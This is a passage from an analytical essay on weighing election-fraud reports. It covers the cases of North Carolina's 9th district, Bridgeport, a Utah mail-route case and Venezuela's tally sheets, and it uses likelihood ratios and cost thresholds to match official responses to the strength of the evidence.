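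Mebane prefers to test the model on real elections. He notes that it found anomalies in French and Mexican elections that courts or election authorities later annulled or found seriously flawed. That is some evidence in its favor, but the model must also find no fraud in honest elections. If it flagged 95% of fraudulent elections and 80% of honest ones, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The Heritage Foundation (2024) reports that Mebane's methods found some fraud in legislative elections in Germany and Canada as well as in Bangladesh and Mexico, so a high rate of false alarms seems likely.

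The model's results don't always cast doubt on the winner. Mebane (2019) applied it to Bolivia and concluded that fraudulent votes had not been decisive. Kirill Kalinin, Mebane's former student, who studies elections in authoritarian countries, told Walker and Huseman that such methods work "well on autocracies" but that he was less sure about democracies. That seems right, because a couple of points in Pennsylvania are much easier to confuse with normal politics than fraud on the Russian scale is.

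### What an anomaly can justify

If a result still looks anomalous after both questions, that is a good reason to check the ballots or the records. The right check depends on what might have caused the anomaly. If a candidate's share is strangely high in one precinct, a hand count can show whether the machine misread the ballots. If turnout is strangely high, officials would instead need to compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the poll book and ask some of the listed voters whether they voted.

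The Election Truth Alliance's *Data Analysts Urge for Audit and Investigation of 2024 Pennsylvania Election Results* (2025) called for the first kind of check, a hand audit of paper records, after the group analyzed three counties. Its leaders accept that statistics alone can't prove fraud, and one of them, Nathan Taylor, has said that only the paper trail can settle the question. That position is reasonable, but the patterns they cite occur in many fair elections, so the patterns give little reason to check those three counties instead of any others.

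Routine audits can detect some kinds of fraud without waiting for an anomaly in the totals. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* (2024) reports that two audits, including one that required every county to check a random sample of its ballots, supported the results before officials certified them. Anyone who still suspects the count should say which kind of fraud those audits would have missed. The alliance sued Pennsylvania officials for a hand count in November 2025. According to Walker and Huseman, a judge dismissed the case but allowed the group to refile, and its August 2026 complaint no longer mentioned Mebane's analysis.

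People who publish an anomaly can also make it easier to check by releasing their data and code with it. Idrobo and his co-authors recommend this to election observers, who often have to work too fast for a full review. In Bolivia, it came to light that the OAS had sorted the times alphabetically only after its analysis files were public, long after Morales had left the country.

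## Reports that led to proven fraud

Some reports of fraud prove true when officials check them. In North Carolina in 2018 and in Bridgeport, Connecticut, in 2023, evidence that people were handling other voters' absentee ballots led to new elections. In Venezuela in 2024, copies of the tally sheets from polling places showed that the government had announced the wrong winner. A 2026 case from Utah is still in court.

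### Absentee ballots in Bladen County

In November 2018, Republican Mark Harris finished 905 votes ahead of Democrat Dan McCready in North Carolina's 9th congressional district, where about 283,000 people had voted. McCready conceded the day after the election, but on November 27 the state elections board unanimously declined to certify the result.

Most of the early reports came from rural Bladen County, at the district's eastern end. WFAE (2018), a public radio station in Charlotte, reported that the state Democratic Party had affidavits from five people, three of them voters who said that somebody had mishandled their absentee ballots. One woman said that the person who collected her incomplete ballot had offered to "finish it herself," according to WRAL's *NC Democrats call for hearing, maybe new election, in 9th District race*. North Carolina law bars most people from collecting someone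 else's ballot. Another woman, Ginger Eason, told a television station that McCrae Dowless, a local political operative, had paid her to collect ballots.

These reports were more credible than most because the voters were describing their own ballots and Eason was admitting to something illegal, which people seldom do falsely. But the loser's party had gathered the affidavits, which covered far too few ballots to close the 905-vote gap.

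If Dowless's workers were filling in some mail ballots and throwing others away, the counties' records should show that unusually many ballots were never returned and that Harris did unusually well among those that were. The table uses figures from the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Investigation of Election Irregularities Affecting Counties Within the 9th Congressional District* (2019).

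| | Bladen (part in the district) | Robeson | Rest of the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who requested a mail ballot and did not vote at all | 26% | 36% | 10% |
| Harris's share of mail votes | 61% | 38% | 36% |

Bladen had both traces. Neighboring Robeson, where Dowless's workers were also active, clearly had only the first, a high rate of unreturned ballots. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist whose analysis McCready's lawyers filed, called the two counties' rates "extreme statistical outliers" (Chapelboro). They had the two highest rates of nonvoting in the state. The affidavits were about Bladen, and a given county would rank in the top two of North Carolina's 100 by chance only 1 time in 50. Bladen's rank is therefore much stronger evidence than an outlier found by searching every county.

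Some ballots may have gone unreturned for innocent reasons, since a hurricane had damaged the area that autumn and some people who request a ballot never vote. But Ansolabehere found that even among people who had voted in most recent elections, 42% of those who requested a mail ballot in the two counties did not vote, compared with 10% elsewhere in the district. Election Updates, a blog hosted by Caltech, showed that Robeson's unreturned ballots were concentrated among requests made in August, a pattern missing in Bladen, so the two counties may not have had quite the same problem.

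Suppose, using invented ratios, that the affidavits were 5 times as likely if there was an organized scheme as if there was not, and the voting records 20 times as likely, which is well below 50 to allow for the hurricane. Someone who first put the chance of a scheme at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to 9% after combining the two. But the board had already referred Bladen's absentee voting to prosecutors after the 2016 election. If that history justified starting at 1 in 10, the same evidence would raise the chance to 92%.

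### The hearing and the new election

Investigators tried to reach 401 voters, interviewed 142 of them and 30 other people, and obtained more than 100,000 pages of records. The board then held a four-day public hearing in February 2019.

Lisa Britt, who had worked for Dowless, testified that he paid his workers in cash, at least $150 for every 50 ballot request forms and at first $125 for every 50 ballots. She admitted filling in votes on ballots that other workers had collected and forging her mother's signature as a witness. A voter, Kimberly Robinson, testified that she had handed over a blank ballot because Dowless usually helped her. The workers mailed ballots in small batches and matched the color of each voter's ink. Dowless once scolded Britt for sticking stamps on upside down because election officials might notice.

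Harris's son John testified that he had warned his father about Dowless. In the 2016 Republican primary, Harris's rival Todd Johnson had won 221 of Bladen's 226 mail votes, and John saw in public data that ballots had arrived in batches. Harris hired Dowless the next year anyway. On the last day of the hearing, Harris called for a new election, and the board voted 5 to 0 to hold one (Los Angeles Times' *New election is ordered in North Carolina congressional race* (2019)).

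The board also found that Bladen poll workers had printed early-voting totals three days before Election Day, which is illegal. The workers said officials had trained them to do it, and the board believed them. This was a serious irregularity, but it wasn't fraud by the poll workers.

The fraud might not have changed the winner. Removing all 679 of Harris's mail votes in the two counties would still leave him 226 ahead, but the missing ballots matter too. If people there had failed to vote at the same 10% rate as elsewhere, about 800 more would have voted. If those 800 and everyone who did vote by mail there had split like mail voters in the rest of the district, the margin would have moved toward McCready by roughly 600 votes, leaving Harris about 300 ahead. But if all 679 votes were illegal and all 800 missing voters preferred McCready, the swing would have been almost 1,500, enough for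 McCready to win.

State law did not require the board to determine whether the fraud had changed the outcome. The board can order a new election when ineligible votes, excluded voters or other irregularities are numerous enough to change the outcome, or when misconduct is so extensive that it taints the whole result. It relied on the second ground and wrote that it could not determine the precise number of ballots affected. Whether the proven fraud had changed the outcome remained uncertain.

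Harris did not run again in 2019, and another Republican, Dan Bishop, beat McCready that September by about two points. Prosecutors charged Dowless, but he died in 2022 before his trial.

### Bridgeport's drop boxes

Joe Ganim, the mayor of Bridgeport, won the September 2023 Democratic primary by 251 votes. His challenger, John Gomes, had led among in-person voters, but absentee ballots put Ganim ahead. Days later the Gomes campaign published security video that appeared to show a city employee, who was also a local Democratic Party officer, making several trips to a drop box with papers.

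This video was much stronger evidence of fraud than the one from State Farm Arena because the act it showed was probably illegal. Connecticut lets only a few people, such as relatives and caregivers, return another voter's ballot, so there are few innocent explanations for someone delivering stacks of them. In a state where anyone may return ballots for others, the same footage would have provided almost no evidence of fraud, with a likelihood ratio near 1.

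Gomes sued, and Judge William Clark saw more footage from the city's cameras. Two women whom Gomes's side identified in the videos declined to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. In November Clark ordered a new primary, concluding that so many ballots had been mishandled that he could not tell who had legitimately won.

He had reason to doubt the result. By the margin formula, if 90% of the mishandled ballots were for Ganim, about 314 of them would account for his lead, out of more than 2,000 absentee votes. The video couldn't show whether voters had marked those ballots themselves, and many of the ballots may have reflected their real choices. Ganim won the new primary in January 2024 and the general election that followed. Prosecutors have since charged several people over absentee ballots in the 2019 and 2023 primaries.

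### Ballots in a Utah dumpster

After the primary of June 23, 2026, voters in Utah County began complaining that their mail ballots had never arrived. Their complaints had led to a federal investigation by early September, according to *Hundreds of Utah County voters say they never received primary ballot* (Tombs, 2026). *Utah postal worker accused of throwing away 300 mail-in ballots* (Beal-Cvetko, 2026) reports that the county clerk checked voting records for the area the complaints came from and found remarkably low participation. Over 95% of Utah's voters use mail ballots, so turnout should be noticeably lower on a route where ballots weren't delivered.

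Prosecutors charged a former letter carrier with throwing more than 300 ballots into a church dumpster around June 3. He pleaded not guilty, according to KIRO 7's *Former Utah postal worker accused of dumping mail ballots in trash* (2026). He told investigators he wanted to finish his shift early, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah postal worker accused of tossing ballots in church dumpster* (2026). If a court accepts both the charge and that explanation, he committed a crime that kept people from voting but did not plot to corrupt the election.

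The missing ballots almost certainly did not decide a countywide race. Daily Herald's *Utah County Primary* (2026) reported first results for one county commission seat of 21,811 votes to 17,179, a lead of 4,632. Discarding 300 unmarked ballots could change a margin by at most about 300 votes, and only if everyone on the route would have voted for the runner-up. If 40% would have voted, and 70% of those for the runner-up, the margin would change by 48 votes. Some may also have voted by another method, which officials were still checking in September. A small local contest decided by a few dozen votes or fewer would deserve a closer look.

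The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah postal worker allegedly threw away ballots* (2026) reports that Justice Department officials used the case to argue for limits on mail voting. Investigators never recovered the ballots. One carrier's actions on one day can't support a general claim about mail voting, but they do support the narrower claim that ballots can disappear for weeks before anyone in authority notices.

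### Venezuela's tally sheets

On the night of July 28, 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, by 51.2% to 44.2%. There were many individual reports of problems, including officials keeping opposition witnesses out of polling places. The opposition had little need for these reports because it had planned to collect the results itself.

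When polls close, each Venezuelan voting machine prints a tally sheet, which poll workers and party witnesses sign. The law entitles the witnesses to copies. Volunteers across the country photographed or scanned them, and within days the opposition had posted them online for anyone to search. The opposition eventually published about 25,000 sheets, covering some 83% of the machines. On those sheets, González had about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%.

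The opposition had obvious reasons to cheat, and its tally sheets were not a random sample, since it had only those its witnesses managed to collect. But it collected so many that the lack of random sampling doesn't affect who won. The Associated Press decoded the machine-readable codes on almost 24,000 sheets, representing 79% of the voting machines, and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. If the other machines handled about as many votes each, roughly 2.7 million votes were missing. Even if Maduro had won all of them, he would have lost by about a million.

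A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample of the tally sheets and found that they had the security features of originals. Forging the rest would have required inventing consistent results for thousands of polling places, and poll workers or Maduro's own witnesses could have exposed a fake by producing the real sheet. An exit poll by Edison Research, which did not rely on the sheets, also put González near 65%.

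The government's own figures had a strange feature. The council reported 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the others. Multiplying the total of 10,058,774 by exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% gives those three numbers, to the nearest vote. In a real count, the shares would almost never be so round. About 10,059 different vote totals lie between one tenth of a percentage point and the next, so the chance of two candidates both landing on the exact one is about 1 in 100 million:

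1/10,059 × 1/10,059 ≈ 1/101,000,000

Someone had evidently calculated the votes from the percentages, so the published numbers were not a count. The percentages could still have been true, since a press officer given only a total and rounded shares might have done the calculation innocently, but the tally sheets proved them false.

Maduro's government said that hackers had attacked the council's systems and that the opposition's sheets were forgeries. In August the supreme court, which the government's allies controlled, said it had reviewed the evidence and confirmed his victory. A cyberattack could explain a delay in sending results, but the council had its own paper sheets. After earlier elections it had published the results from each voting machine, but this time it never did. Those results would have settled the dispute in Maduro's favor if he had won, so the council's failure to publish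 them is strong evidence that he did not win. He began a new term in January 2025.

### What the cases had in common

It is tempting to turn these cases into a profile of real fraud. The table tests five likely features.

| Feature | North Carolina | Bridgeport | Utah | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable paper | Yes, request forms and envelopes | Partly, but video mattered more | No, the ballots are gone | Yes, signed tally sheets |
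| Testimony from participants | Yes | No, they declined to answer | Yes, a statement to investigators | Not needed |
| Cluster in one place | Two counties | One city's drop boxes | One mail route | No, nationwide |
| Anomaly the reports predicted | Yes | Weak | Yes, low turnout | Yes, sheets that contradict the totals |
| Margin small enough to matter | Possibly | Yes | Not countywide | No, officials announced a lead of about 700,000 |

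Confessions are powerful evidence, but the Bridgeport case succeeded without them. Fraud by a few people with limited reach is typically clustered, while a government that controls the announcement of results can cheat everywhere at once. Ganim's lead in absentee votes was only a weak sign of fraud because campaigns often do better by mail for lawful reasons.

A small margin gives people more reason to cheat, but it also makes an investigation more likely. If Harris had won by 20,000 votes, the five affidavits might have led to a few local charges and no hearing.

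In all four cases, records kept for ordinary reasons could have contradicted the reports. Bladen's return rates might have been normal, the cameras might have shown voters dropping off their own ballots, turnout on the Utah route might have matched its neighbors', and the tally sheets might have favored Maduro. Many of the false reports of 2020 failed when they were checked against such records.

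### The frauds nobody found

This list includes only frauds that were discovered, so it may describe careless cheats better than cheats in general. Suppose investigators exposed 80 of 100 careless schemes and 10 of 100 careful ones. Careless schemes would then make up 89% of the known cases, though they were only half of the total.

Dowless's career suggests that this concern is real. In the May 2018 primary, 22% of Bladen's voters used mail ballots, far more than elsewhere in the district, and 96% of those votes were for Harris, WFAE reported. Harris won the primary narrowly, and the result stood. After the 2016 election, Dowless himself had filed a complaint alleging that a Democratic-leaning group was running an "absentee ballot mill" in Bladen (WFAE). The governor's campaign, then losing a close race, took up the allegation. The allegation had a partisan motive, but Bladen's absentee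 ballots still warranted scrutiny.

Officials can partly correct for this by checking places that nobody has complained about. After every election, they could publish each county's share of unreturned mail ballots and phone a few randomly chosen absentee voters there to ask whether they marked and sealed their own ballots. If 1 in 5 of a county's ballots had passed through a scheme like Dowless's, and voters answered truthfully, 20 calls would have a 99% chance of finding at least one affected voter. A scheme that touched 1 ballot in 500 would usually go undetected, but it would rarely change a result.

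### Matching the response to the evidence

Ignoring a true report can do harm, and so can believing a false one. The board's 2016 referral led to no charges before the 2018 election, and Dowless went on collecting ballots. False reports harmed Ruby Freeman in Atlanta and citizens who were wrongly flagged in Texas. But officials can act on a report without believing it, because some responses do very little harm if the report is wrong.

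Let c be the cost of acting on a false report and b the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting is worthwhile when the chance p that the report is true satisfies

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If an inquiry takes 5 hours of a clerk's time and missing a real fraud does as much harm as wasting 1,000 hours, the inquiry is worth making when the chance of fraud is above 5 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.5%. A report that is 99% likely to have an innocent explanation can therefore justify a phone call, but not an arrest or even a headline.

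| Response | Cost if the report is false | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | A few minutes | A statement of what somebody saw, where and when |
| Local inquiry | Hours or days of staff time | A small but real chance of fraud, and records that could settle it |
| Audit or full investigation | Much more money, and sometimes a delayed result | Reports and records that agree, or a routine rule that requires no reports |
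| Prosecution | An innocent person's liberty, savings and reputation | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt against that person |
| Annulment | Every lawful vote in the contest | Near-certainty about the fraud and serious doubt about who won |

Logging complaints matters because one missing ballot in Eagle Mountain, the Utah city where the carrier worked, could have been a wrong address. Only a list would show that several complaints came from the same area. Inquiries also need to start early, since video gets overwritten and voters forget. Costlier responses need stronger reports, except for routine audits, which are meant to catch problems nobody reported.

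A prosecution decides whether a person committed a crime, and an annulment depends on whether the election result is reliable, so either can succeed where the other fails. When Dowless refused to testify, the board counted his silence against him, which a criminal jury may not do. Prosecutors in Utah may win a conviction against the carrier without casting doubt on any result. A judge may also let a result stand even when the illegal votes exceed the winning margin, as happened with Washington's 2004 race for governor.

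Annulling an election should require meeting the strictest standard because it punishes people who did nothing wrong. The North Carolina order set aside about 283,000 votes, nearly all of them lawful, and left the district without a representative for more than eight months. If any proven fraud could void an election, a campaign expecting to lose could also arrange a few obvious forgeries and demand a new election. The number of tainted ballots should therefore be at least comparable to the margin, even when nobody can count them exactly. In the 9th district, the board tied at least 1,019 ballot request forms to Dowless and his workers, more than Harris's lead of 905.
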